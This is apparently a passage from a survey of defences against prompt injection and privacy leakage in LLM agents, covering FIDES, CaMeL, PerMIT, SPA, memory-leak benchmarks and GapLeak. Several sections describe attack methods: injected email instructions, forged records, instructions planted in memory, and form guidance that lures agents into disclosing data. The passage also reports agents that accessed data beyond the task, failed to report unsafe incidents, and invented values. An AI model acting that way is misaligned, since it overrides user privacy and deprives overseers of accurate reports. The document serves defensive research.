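Costa and colleagues' tests required a trusted action for bank transfers, both rules for adding people to a calendar event, and only one of the two rules for sending email. A user could therefore ask the agent to forward a file to a new dentist who was not yet on the list, because the request came from a trusted source.

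### An email that asks for a medical file

Suppose Anna asks the agent to deal with her latest email. A stranger posing as her dental practice has written it, and it tells the agent to forward her medical file. Only Anna and her doctor may read the file. The labels would change like this:

| Step | Integrity | Permitted readers | What the planner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna makes her request | Trusted | Anyone | The request |
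| The agent fetches the email | Email untrusted | Anna, the sender | A handle |
| The planner opens the handle | Context now untrusted | Anna, the sender | The email and its instruction |
| The planner fetches the medical file | Result untrusted | Anna | A handle |
| The planner tries to email the file to the stranger | Context untrusted | Anna | A refusal |

The file's result becomes untrusted because an untrusted context led the planner to fetch it. Only Anna may read the result, because only she may read both the email and the file. The final call fails both rules, since the decision to make it came from an untrusted context and the stranger may not read the file. The program refuses the call even though the email has completely misled the planner.

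The outcome depends on the policy. Suppose Anna instead says, "Send my medical file to the address in this email." The planner could have the quarantined model extract the address and then pass it to the email tool as a handle, which would keep the context trusted. FIDES allows a policy that also requires a trusted recipient, which would block this call. But the version of the trusted-action rule used in the tests ignored the labels on a tool's inputs, so it would let the file go to whatever address the attacker had supplied, as in the example with Bob.

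### What may return to the planner

Some plans depend on what a message contains. For example, an agent may need to create a calendar event only if an email requests a meeting. Willison's original proposal let the planner receive a choice from a fixed list, because ordinary software can check that the choice is on the list.

FIDES adds the type of answer to the label. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information. A choice from k items carries at most log₂ k bits, so a choice from four carries at most two. Free text has no fixed limit. In the meeting example, the quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planner reads the answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants, and the planner uses a handle to pass them to the calendar without reading them.

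A policy can then accept actions that depend on one untrusted bit and reject actions that depend on free text, because one bit is too little to hold an instruction such as "forward the medical file". The attacker may still be able to change a no to a yes and create a false appointment.

One bit can also be highly private, such as whether a file mentions a psychiatric diagnosis. Repeated questions reveal more, and 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰). FIDES does not count the answers, because combining two yes-or-no labels produces another yes-or-no label. PlanTwin's disclosure budget limits such accumulation, but for descriptions of files rather than answers about their contents.

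### Branching on a secret

A plan can reveal private data without sending any of it. Consider this program:

```
if mentions_diabetes(medical_file):
    book("diabetes clinic")
else:
    book("general practice")
```

The planner wrote both clinic names before anyone opened the file, so neither name is private. But anyone who sees the booking can infer whether the file mentions diabetes. Researchers call this an implicit flow, because the private data affect which action the agent takes rather than what it sends.

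FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that for any fixed sequence of actions, changing the private data does not change what an outsider can observe. This does not cover the choice of sequence, so private data can still leak as in the example above. A stronger property, noninterference, would also prevent private data from affecting that choice. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after a tool might have read private data.

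CaMeL has a strict mode that tracks implicit flows, but with gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues report two criticisms from *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which defines a form of noninterference for agents. One is that the interpreter can miss the effect of a branch that does not run. Suppose a variable starts as "no" and changes to "yes" only if a file mentions diabetes. If it doesn't, the variable can keep its original label, even though "no" now reveals that the file does not mention diabetes.

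The other criticism is that CaMeL retries programs that fail. Whether a policy check fails can depend on hidden data, so repeated failures can leak information. Garby and colleagues' definition of noninterference also does not cover what an observer learns from whether a program ever finishes.

### Attack and utility results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. Attackers plant instructions in the data that the tools return. The table shows successful attacks after the researchers had removed false alarms by hand, and the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, averaged across the four settings:

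| Agent | Policy checks | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Off | 152 | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| Ordinary agent | On | 0 | 41.9 | 44.4 |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 60.6 | 77.6 |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50.0 | 60.8 |

The checks stopped every attack, even for the ordinary agent. Hiding values behind handles mainly helped the agent finish more tasks under those checks. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's task completion rate was about 16 points higher than that of an ordinary agent with the same checks, but about 23 points lower than that of an ordinary agent without checks. Many of the failures with GPT-4o were unavoidable under the policy. In several banking tasks, for instance, the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a file, but reading the file makes the context untrusted.

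AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers added their own. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but in real use no one would know in advance where attacks will appear. They did not count attacks that only changed the text of an answer, such as making the agent praise a particular hotel, because FIDES is not designed to prevent them.

For CaMeL, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports a test on AgentDojo with GPT-5.2. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time even without a defence. The researchers therefore added 108 attacks that forge data, for example by making part of a message look like a separate record from a trusted person:

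| Defence | Successful data attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | 23.1% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0.0% |

Because of a bug, normal mode did little better than having no policies. Values extracted by the quarantined model lost their untrusted label and passed the checks. Strict mode stopped all the attacks, but the agent completed only 36.5% of harmless tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence. That is a large loss of usefulness for most users, although it might be justified for an agent that handles medical files.

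CaMeL's basic design seems to reduce task completion less with stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this design, without policies, on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. Task completion fell by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

They also found that protecting each agent separately does not protect a team of agents. In one test, an agent read a database that contained a hidden instruction and returned the text to a coordinating agent. The coordinator included the text in its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed job applicants' details to the attacker. To prevent this, they pass such values separately from the instructions, so that the receiving planner gets only handles.

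Across the five models, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with separate protection, and never with the remedy. None succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without a defence. The researchers warn against treating this as immunity, because attackers who adapt to a model have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition.

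### Planning with fewer interruptions

When a check fails, the agent can ask the user for approval instead of stopping. Willison warned in 2023 that users who receive too many such requests learn to click "OK" without reading them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner receives the labels and the policy for each tool. Before opening a handle, the planner must explain why it needs the contents and list the tool calls it expects to make next.

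Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. Suppose an email lists ten errands that the user wants done. If the planner reads the email without endorsement, the user may have to approve ten separate actions, whereas endorsing the email takes one decision.

On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals on average over all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES, 73.2% compared with 75.7%. With o3-mini and no approvals allowed, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks, FIDES completed 50.1%, and an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action completed 24.3%.

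No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted how often the agent would have had to ask and assumed the user would agree. In practice, endorsement makes a single mistake more serious, because if the user misses an attacker's instruction among the ten errands, the planner will treat it as trusted. Approving each action would give the user another chance to notice it.

Prudentia has no similar shortcut for private data. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether to release something depends on the situation, so the user should approve each release separately. This reasoning is consistent with contextual integrity.

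### Prompt Flow Integrity

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a similar separation using two agents. A trusted agent handles trusted data and can use sensitive tools. An untrusted agent processes outside text with restricted access, so an injected instruction cannot make it open the user's mail or files. The trusted agent receives outside text only as a data ID, another form of handle.

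This separation protects private data earlier than FIDES's label check does. In FIDES, the planner may give the quarantined model a private file and an untrusted email in the same question. The answer then carries the restrictions of both, and the policy has to prevent it from reaching the wrong person. Prompt Flow Integrity tries to keep the private file away from the component that reads the attacker's text, much as AirGapAgent does.

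Isolation is not enough when the user's request depends on outside text. If a user asks the agent to find an installation guide and follow it, a false guide can misdirect the agent without any hidden instruction. Prompt Flow Integrity therefore also checks whether untrusted data would influence a sensitive action and, if so, prompts the user to authorise the action.

On AgentDojo, the share of tasks that the agent completed while resisting attacks rose from 27.84% to 55.67%, and no attack succeeded. This measure combines utility and security, so it can't be compared directly with the completion rates for FIDES.

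### Whether FIDES leaves enforcement to the model

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim and colleagues argue that an agent should not rely on a language model to enforce privacy rules when an attacker can influence what the model reads. One defence relied solely on a prompt telling the model to follow a strict sequence of identity and consent checks. Earlier attacks extracted 1.9–3.0% of the sensitive items, but three new ones extracted 43.8–75.6%. One of the new attacks asks the agent to reply "completed" by email and write the private details in a shared document, so that the model does not connect the request with the disclosure.

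Shim and colleagues also state that the language model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement, but in the FIDES paper's published algorithm, a separate program does this. The model proposes a tool call, and the program compares the labels with the policy and runs the call only if the check passes. The model decides what to open and which tools to request, but it cannot skip the check, even if an email persuades it to try.

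They did not test FIDES, partly because they could not connect it to their benchmarks. If FIDES labelled the outside party's messages as untrusted, its email rule would probably stop the agent from writing a diagnosis into a document that the attacker can read. Another of their attacks, in which the agent deletes the false records from a list of true and false ones, could be harder to stop. If the user has asked the agent to tidy the list, and the policy lets the planner act on yes-or-no answers, the remaining records could reveal which ones are true. Explicit secrecy does not cover this leak, because it comes from the agent's choice of actions.

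The paper's own defence, FlowSeal, also places a program between the agent and its tools. But when the agent has read private records and tries to write to an unknown recipient, the program has a separate language model check whether the text reveals any of those records. For these releases, FlowSeal relies on a model's judgement more than FIDES does, though it can approve harmless messages that a strict label check would block. Its confidentiality proof assumes that the model never wrongly approves a release. FlowSeal limited leakage to 0–3.3% of sensitive items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks.

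### What the planner's host can read

FIDES treats the planner's model as trusted and assumes that attackers cannot observe what the model receives or produces. Kolluri and colleagues make the same assumption for Prudentia and attribute it to CaMeL as well. These designs therefore don't need to hide private data from the company that hosts the planner. But a user may want to keep a medical file from that company even when the file comes from their own doctor and is entirely trustworthy.

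FIDES could in principle hide such a file, because its algorithm creates a handle whenever either label is more restrictive than the context's. In the AgentDojo tests, however, Costa and colleagues created handles only for untrusted data, so private data with a trusted label went straight into the planner's context. Even if FIDES hid the file at first, the planner could open the handle, and a remote host would then receive the contents.

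CaMeL offers more protection here, although its main purpose is to stop prompt injection. Its planner writes the program from the user's request and never receives the tool outputs. Willison points out that the quarantined model has an easier task than the planner, so a smaller model running on the user's device could handle it. The cloud company would then receive the request, which may be sensitive, but not the emails or files.

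## Keeping memory apart between tasks

FIDES and CaMeL mainly protect one request at a time, but many assistants have persistent memory, a store of facts and results that the agent can use in later conversations. If a user shares a medication list before a dental appointment, the agent can still access it when writing to a landlord. If the agent saves a web page that contains a hidden instruction, that instruction can mislead it a month later.

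*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie et al., 2026) treats privacy and security as separate requirements for a memory system. Privacy means that information leaves memory only when the context makes that appropriate. Security means that hostile content does not enter memory, stay there or influence the agent. A system can meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, a memory that accepts only text typed by the user would keep out an attacker's instructions, but the agent could still tell the user's landlord about a diagnosis stored there.

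### What assistants store

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) reports an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. The researchers gave the assistants personal details of two fictional users over many conversations, then asked them what they remembered. The memory visible to users contained about 20% less than the assistants had stored. After the researchers deleted everything, all five assistants still revealed some details. In a proof-of-concept test, Gemini leaked stored details to an outside email recipient at a rate of 31.9%.

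Text can enter memory without the user intending it. When the fictional users pasted text that happened to contain words such as "remember", Copilot stored 25% more sensitive details and Claude 15% more.

An operating system stops one program from reading another's memory. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate equivalent in the agents it studied, where successive tools shared one context.

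### Counting leaks over many tasks

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models use a large memory. Each of its ten fictional users has about 147 attributes, based on life events such as a promotion or a spouse's infidelity, and about 46 tasks, such as applying to a bank officer for a loan. For each task, the model receives all the user's memories and writes a message to the recipient.

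GPT-5 judged whether each attribute suited each task from the viewpoints of people with strong, moderate and weak privacy concerns. The researchers kept a label only when all the judgements agreed. On average, a task had 6.7 attributes that the message needed and 83.7 that it should withhold, which left about 56 unlabelled.

Completeness is the share of needed attributes that the model includes. The privacy measure, Violation@n, counts an attribute as leaked if it appears even once where it should not:

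```
Violation@n = share of attributes that the model reveals
              in at least one task where it should withhold them,
              over n runs of each task
```

These are the results for five models from 2024 and 2025, with five runs per task:

| Model | Violation@5 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
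| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The leaks included a divorce case number in a message to an employer's benefits office and a nursing licence suspension in a message to a landlord. The judging model counted only values that a message stated in full, so the rates leave out hints and partial disclosures. GPT-5 was also scored against its own labels, which may have helped it.

With one run per task, GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. The rate cannot fall as tasks are added, because each leak counts permanently. Counting leaks this way is reasonable for privacy, since a landlord who has received private information cannot unlearn it, but the rise does not mean that the model became more likely to leak information.

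GPT-5's violation rate rose from 9.6% after one run of the tasks to 25.1% after five, which suggests that some attributes leaked repeatedly and others only occasionally. The rate would have stayed at 9.6% if the same attributes had leaked every time, and would have reached about 40% (1 − 0.904⁵) if every attribute had been equally likely to leak in each run.

A separate test supports keeping unneeded memories out of the context. When the researchers added inappropriate attributes while holding the number of needed ones constant, GPT-5's violations rose steadily and completeness stayed about the same. Instructions to share less information reduced violations, but they also reduced completeness.

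Sorting memories by topic would prevent only some of these leaks. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the needed financial details but also leaked 14.3% of the unneeded ones. Splitting a memory can also change its meaning. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that some CIMemories entries refer to the user only as "he", so they become unclear when separated from the entry that names him.

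Another option is to train the model on contextual integrity. In *It Takes Two* (2026), the violation rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached about 26% after 48 CIMemories tasks, but stayed below 5% with this training. The trained model still has the whole memory in its context.

### Leaks in conversation

*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) extended CIMemories to conversations between two agents. One agent acts for a user, and the other plays the recipient, such as a landlord, and has a different fictional user's memories. Pairing each of the ten users with the nine others across 49 tasks gives 4,410 combinations. The leakage rate is the share of inappropriate attributes revealed anywhere in one conversation. Unlike Violation@n, it does not accumulate over tasks, so the two are not comparable.

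Qwen3-4B-Thinking leaked about 1.6% of the attributes that were inappropriate to share in a one-turn conversation and 4.9% over six turns. Llama-3.1-8B stayed below about 1% at both lengths, but also shared fewer of the attributes the task needed. In the six-turn conversations, most models leaked the most in the first one or two turns and less in each later turn, but the total still grew because later turns revealed new attributes.

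Sharma and colleagues report that an instruction to protect privacy cut leakage by about 61%, from an average of 17.8% to 7.0%, with almost no loss of completeness. However, the paper's averages for individual models are all below 5%, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. The Qwen models leaked slightly more when they reasoned before answering, although Mireshghallah and colleagues had found that reasoning reduced violations in a larger Qwen model. All seven models that spoke for the user were open-weight, and most were small.

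### Extracting stored records

Some agents store past requests and retrieve similar ones as examples for new tasks. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested whether someone who can only send requests to such an agent can recover the stored ones. The researchers attacked a health records agent and an online shopping agent, each with 200 stored requests. With 30 attacking prompts, they extracted 50 requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

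During the attack, the health agent retrieved 55 different records and the shopping agent retrieved 27. Nearly every record that entered the model's context therefore leaked, and the other records stayed private because the agents never retrieved them.

Giving each user a separate memory helps keep their information from other users. In *PiSAs* (2026), a test of agents working for several people, information reached someone not allowed to see it in 10.1% of cases when agents had only private memories, and in 36.5% when they also had a shared one. But the shared memory also helped agents complete more of their tasks with fewer messages between them.

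But separate accounts do not help when the attacker controls a tool that the user's own agent calls. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes such an attack, which recovered up to 47% of stored records after the user triggered it 20 times.

### SPA: labels that stay with stored values

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies CaMeL's method, planning every step in advance, to a series of requests. The minimiser in *SPA* is ordinary software that checks each plan before any tool runs and stores the results. A plan can contain only six kinds of step: retrieving a stored value, calling a tool, questioning a quarantined model, showing something to the user, branching and looping. If the check fails, SPA stops and does not let the planner try again.

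SPA stores each result as a value, its labels and a short description. Later planners receive the description but not the value. An earlier planner wrote the description before any tool had returned data, so hostile text in the value cannot affect the description.

As in FIDES, the labels cover confidentiality and trust. Each tool has a limit on the confidentiality of its inputs and a minimum level of trust:

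```
confidentiality(input) ≤ limit(tool)
trust(input)           ≥ minimum(tool)
```

Suppose the confidentiality levels are public, personal and medical. The dental practice's form accepts medical data, but a travel site's form accepts nothing above personal. A medication list would then go through these steps:

| Stage | What happens | Label on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's request | The user asks the agent to fetch the list from a clinic's website and keep it for the dentist | Medical |
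| Storage | SPA stores "warfarin" with the description "current medications" | Medical |
| Thursday's request | The user asks the agent to book a diving trip and answer the site's health question | Planner receives only the description |
| Thursday's plan | The planner proposes to retrieve the list, have the quarantined model summarise it and send the summary to the travel site | Medical, for both list and summary |
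| Check | The label exceeds the travel form's limit | SPA rejects the plan |

The travel site receives nothing, but the agent doesn't book the trip either. A plan to send the same list to the dental practice would pass the confidentiality check.

SPA would also reject a plan to book snorkelling if the list mentions a blood thinner and diving if it doesn't. Both bookings would depend on the list, so both would get its medical label. FIDES's guarantee does not cover such implicit flows. Because SPA checks labels, not values, the rejection does not reveal what is on the list.

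These rules have two gaps. First, the confidentiality limit is set for each tool, not each recipient, so an email tool that is allowed to send medical data to a dentist can also send it to a travel agent. Second, the planner receives records of earlier requests. If the user had typed "I take warfarin" on Monday, the planner could copy "warfarin" into Thursday's plan, where it would get the label of Thursday's request instead of a medical label.

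### What SPA's checks cost

Girrens and Wang converted AgentDojo's tasks into conversations of two to five requests, in which later requests use earlier results. The planner was GPT-5.4 nano. All figures are percentages:

| What the planner receives from memory | Label checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and descriptions | Off | 65.9 | 0.6 |
| Descriptions only | Off | 62.5 | 0.3 |
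| Descriptions only | On | 35.3 | 0.2 |

Hiding the values lowered task completion by only 3.4 points. Without label checks, the planner retrieved the right kind of stored result in 95.4% of cases where one was available. Turning on the checks lowered task completion by another 27 points, mostly because ordinary tasks often pass outside data to tools that require trusted input. To pay an emailed invoice, for example, the agent has to use an account number from outside.

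The attacks almost never succeeded even without label checks, so this test gives little evidence of how much the checks add. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack only weakly tests hostile text that stays in memory until a later request. The tests also count attackers' successes, not private facts sent to the wrong ordinary recipient, so the case that SPA protects secrets in memory depends mainly on its design.

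### PerMIT: reading only trusted memory

In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) focus on hostile text in memory. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) describes the kind of attack they want to stop. An email plants text in the agent's memory, where it has no effect until the user discusses a sensitive topic such as health or tax. The text then makes the agent send the user's information to the attacker.

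PerMIT trusts only text that the user has typed and values that someone has approved. A protected model plans the work and calls tools. It can read trusted memory but receives only handles for the rest. A second model, the reader, searches untrusted memory and has no tools. The protected model uses memory through seven operations:

| Operation | Purpose | What the protected model receives |
|---|---|---|
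| Write | Store its own note | Acknowledgement |
| Recall | Fetch a particular item | The text if trusted, otherwise a handle |
| Fill | Have the reader search untrusted memory | A handle, even if the reader finds nothing |
| Crystallize | Have the reader write a structured summary | A handle |
| Display | Show an item to the user | Acknowledgement |
| Confirm | Request approval of an exact value for a named use | The decision; an approved value becomes readable |
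| Evict | Delete an item | Acknowledgement |

In the paper's worked example, the agent searches the web for a dentist and saves a page with a hidden instruction to forward the user's files. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to the user's sister. The protected model requests a search of untrusted memory, gets a handle to the result without reading the text, and puts the handle in the email. Before the email goes out, PerMIT displays the exact text behind the handle, so the user can approve it if it is the phone number or refuse it if it is the planted instruction.

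Unlike SPA's planner, the protected model can change its plan during the task, using whatever the user has approved.

### What the theorems prove

Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems about PerMIT and used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check the proofs for a single user's memory.

Under Action Integrity, every value passed to a sensitive tool is exactly what the user typed or exactly what they approved for that tool. This assumes that an approval reflects what the user wants, so a careless approval would still let a hostile value through.

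Reasoning Integrity compares two runs with the same typed requests and the same random choices but different untrusted memories:

```
same displays and decisions  ⇒  same behaviour by the protected model
```

Hostile text can therefore influence the protected model only by changing what the confirmation screen shows or the decision made there. The screen could still show a believable but false phone number.

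Both theorems assume that the software labels data by source and displays them faithfully. The Lean proofs cover a model of the software, so a programming error could still break the protection. Jiang and colleagues found such an error in a different defence supplied with Trojan Hippo. After an email search, the software failed to update the record that the email-sending tool checked. With the language model GLM-5, two of 20 attacks succeeded in each of two memory setups, although the policy should have blocked them.

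### Who confirms, and at what cost

A person or a language model can make the confirmation decisions. Jiang and colleagues tested several options on Trojan Hippo with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4. The table shows the range across these models, in percentages. The usefulness score averages seven tests of harmless tasks:

| Memory and decision-maker | Successful attacks | Usefulness | Harmless requests rejected |
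|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary searchable memory, no defence | 0–80 | 68–99 | – |
| PerMIT, approving everything | 0–10 | 89–97 | – |
| PerMIT, always deciding correctly | 0 | 89–97 | 0 |
| PerMIT, same model decides | 0 | 83–93 | 9–14 |
| PerMIT, small Qwen model decides | 0 | 71–84 | 8–32 |

Even when PerMIT approved everything, at most 10% of attacks succeeded. So most of the protection in this test came before the approval decision, and the models making that decision had few attacks to catch. Jiang and colleagues leave open how well those models would resist text written to fool them.

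The harmless tests needed about one confirmation each. No people took part, so the results do not show how long users would take or how often they would approve without reading. PerMIT reduces the number of requests by reusing an approval for the same value and tool. The approval is not limited to a particular recipient or purpose, so once the user has approved the dentist's number for email, the agent can email it to anyone.

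Users can also share approvals. Once enough of them have approved an item, others can use it without confirming it themselves. In a simulated community of 120 users, this cut required approvals by 38%. Sharing approvals suits general knowledge, such as how to fix a phone's settings, better than private facts.

### A diagnosis that the user typed

PerMIT does less to keep secrets from leaving memory. If the user types a diagnosis while preparing for a doctor's appointment, PerMIT marks it as trusted. The protected model can then read it in every later session and pass it to any tool without confirmation. Even without an attacker, the agent could still cause the kind of leak that CIMemories measures, such as telling a landlord about a suspended licence.

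A medication list that the agent fetched from a clinic's website gets more protection, because PerMIT treats it as untrusted and asks before releasing it for the first time. SPA could refuse to send the list to a travel site, even one the user had used before, if the site's tool has a low enough confidentiality limit.

Protecting typed facts as well would require choosing which memories to recall for each task, much as AirGapAgent selects fields from a profile. Goel and colleagues argue that the memory system should make this choice instead of the agent, because an agent tends to use whatever helps with its task and several agents may share one memory. In their tests, rules about what to recall reduced inappropriate disclosure but made the agent less helpful.

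## GapLeak: when a minimised agent fetches data it was not given

Giving an agent only a small part of the vault for a task protects the rest if the agent has no other way to reach it. Agents that operate a browser often have another way, because they work inside the user's logged-in accounts and can open an order history or an address book themselves. *GapLeak*, by researchers at Queen's University in Canada, tests what such agents do when a website requests something the user did not supply.

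### A return form with one field missing

The researchers divide the user's data into two groups. L contains the sources that the user provides for the task. H contains more sensitive sources that the user has not provided but the agent can still open. An information gap exists when a form requests a field g that H can fill and L cannot:

```
authorised data:  L
reachable data:   L ∪ H     (L and H do not overlap)
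gap:              g ∉ L  and  g ∈ H
```

Suppose a user wants to return a pair of headphones and gives the agent a short summary with the item's name, the purchase date and the reason for the return. The shop's form also requires the order number. The leak then develops in three stages:

1. The agent searches the user's account for the order number.
2. On the way it opens pages with other orders, billing details and saved addresses, and their text enters its context.
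3. The form has optional fields with helpful-sounding guidance. One suggests that a summary of earlier support chats could reduce follow-up, and another that a saved household contact could help with coordination. The agent fills them in from the pages it has just read.

The attacker is the website's operator, who controls only the form's fields, guidance and error messages. The form contains no hidden text and no instruction to visit the account pages, so a prompt injection filter has nothing to detect. The agent works on the user's own task throughout. The leaked data may include other people's details, such as a relative's saved address.

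### Four tasks, three frameworks, six models

The researchers built websites for a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical intake form. Each had a neutral version and a manipulated version with the same required fields. They tested three agent frameworks (BrowserUse, DoBrowser and Agent-E) with six main models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and ran each available combination ten times.

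With an information gap and a manipulated website, average disclosure was about 37%, combining scores of 36.2% for the user's own data and 38.6% for other people's. Both scores measure how much of the sensitive material the agent submitted when it completed the task, not the share of runs that leaked.

That share follows from two other results, the percentage of runs that completed the task and the percentage that completed it without any unauthorised disclosure:

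| What the agent received | Website | Completed | Completed without disclosure | Share of completed runs that disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary materials | Neutral | 62.0% | 29.7% | 52% |
| Complete summary, so no gap | Manipulated | 59.1% | 31.1% | 47% |
| Summary with a gap | Manipulated | 41.1% | 10.3% | 75% |
| Summary with a gap, mild privacy advice | Manipulated | 38.3% | 20.8% | 46% |
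| Summary with a gap, strict rules | Manipulated | 29.8% | 23.3% | 22% |

The researchers report that closing the gap more than halved the amount disclosed. The share of completed runs that disclosed anything fell less, from 75% to 47%. The effect varied by task. On product returns with BrowserUse, closing the gap cut Claude Haiku 4.5's disclosure score for the user's own data from 58.1% to zero.

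In travel booking, closing the gap made several models disclose more. When the gap was present, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models completed bookings from the summary and calendar and left the optional fields blank. Once the summary was complete, they followed the form's guidance and opened sensitive sources to fill those fields. Because they had completed bookings without H, this scenario may not have contained a true gap.

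Guidance can also cause leaks when nothing is missing. When the agents had all the ordinary materials for a product return, the manipulated form raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 2.6% to 91.9% and GPT-5.4's from 0% to 85.8%.

In the job application, the missing field was an email address. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Gemini models invented an address instead of searching for the real one. They disclosed nothing private, but the employer received a false address and all of those applications failed.

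### What counts as unauthorised

The researchers classify every optional field as unauthorised, which is too strict for some forms. Giving a clinic an emergency contact is normal, yet they count it as third-party disclosure. The third-party disclosure score was close to 100% even on the neutral medical form.

The basic prompt is also ambiguous. It asks the agent to "start with" the summary, gives the address of the folder or account that holds everything else, and does not forbid reading further. A human assistant might reasonably take this as permission. The runs without privacy rules therefore show what agents do by default, not whether they disobey instructions.

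Other evidence suggests that this default is common. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) exposed agents to ordinary errors, such as missing files and web pages, with no attacker present. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs, the agents did something unsafe that a grading model rated as medium or high severity, and they did not report half of these incidents to the user. When a requested file did not exist, agents running GPT-5 accessed local data outside the task in 53 of 72 runs. Several of the agents had full access to the file system, a setup many people use.

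### Rules that the agent is supposed to follow

*GapLeak* tested strict rules that listed the sources the agent could use and the fields it could submit, and required it to leave all other fields blank. It reports that disclosure still occurred in 77% of completed tasks and that task success fell to 30%. The paper's detailed results match the 30% but not the 77%. If 29.8% of runs succeeded and 23.3% succeeded without disclosure, about 22% of the successful runs disclosed something. The 77% is probably the share of all runs that either failed or disclosed something.

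Strict rules therefore worked better than the headline result suggests. Some of the failures under these rules also come from the definition of success, which requires a correct value in every required field. If only the order history contains the order number, an agent that obeys the rules and leaves the field blank fails. A run can also count as clean even if the agent searched the order history, as long as it submitted nothing beyond the required fields. On product returns, clean successes rose from 21.7% to 56.7% under strict rules, presumably because agents still fetched the missing value but ignored the optional fields.

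In the medical scenario, strict rules eliminated disclosure to the website, but the agents kept opening sensitive records. If the model runs in the cloud, its provider receives those records even when the clinic does not.

Restricting where an agent can search does not help if the data are already in its context for a legitimate reason. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested whether a stated policy protects such data. Five Claude and DeepSeek models received a fictional user's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, along with a request to draft a product offer through a tool call. In most sessions a memo from the attacker pressed for the four details, for example by claiming that the launch could not proceed without them. The researchers varied the privacy policy:

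| Policy in the prompt | Sessions that leaked |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 |
| Share as little as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four details unless authorised | 14 of 30 |
| Do not send them for this purpose or to this recipient, whatever a memo claims | 8 of 30 |

Of the 90 sessions with a stated restriction, 40 leaked. Across all 60 leaking sessions, including those with no stated restriction, an average of 3.25 of the profile's four details were exposed. All eight leaks under the strictest policy came from the three Claude models, and none from the two DeepSeek models. Each model had only six sessions per policy, which is too few to rank the models. Claude Haiku 4.5's low overall rate is especially uncertain because the scoring program could read a tool call in only 14 of its 24 responses.

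Dong and colleagues captured the proposed calls without running them, so the leaks are attempted disclosures. A monitor that read only the models' explanations would have missed many of them. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions, and none of their responses contained the wording about exceptions the researchers searched for.

### Checking the form before submission

*GapLeak* proposes that a separate model, GPT-5.5, inspect the completed form just before submission, so the remedy does not depend on the agent limiting the data it uses. This check needs the user's summary, the list of required fields and the values the agent entered. If an optional field contains information that is not from the summary, the system clears that field.

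The researchers tested this with three models on all four tasks. The disclosure score fell from 32.4% to 1.2% for the user's data and from 43.9% to 1.4% for other people's, reductions of more than 96%. Task success stayed at 65.0%, which the design guarantees because the check never changes a required field.

The user therefore sets only part of the policy, by deciding what goes into the summary. The website sets the rest by marking fields as required. This is a serious weakness when the website's operator is the attacker. A shop could make the household contact a required field, and the check would let through whatever the agent entered. The tests did not include this attack, since the neutral and manipulated forms had the same required fields. Even so, GPT-5.4 got some private details past the check by writing an applicant's employer and job title in the required field for professional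 experience.

The check also tests where a value came from, not whether the form needs it. If the summary says the user is returning headphones because of a hearing problem, the agent could repeat that reason in any optional field.

A check before the final submission could also come too late, because a web page's scripts can read a field while the agent is typing, and a form with several pages may send each one separately. By then the agent's model would already have received the account pages, and the company that runs the checking model would receive the completed form too. The researchers expect human approval at this stage to have a similar weakness, because the user would see a form that already seems complete.

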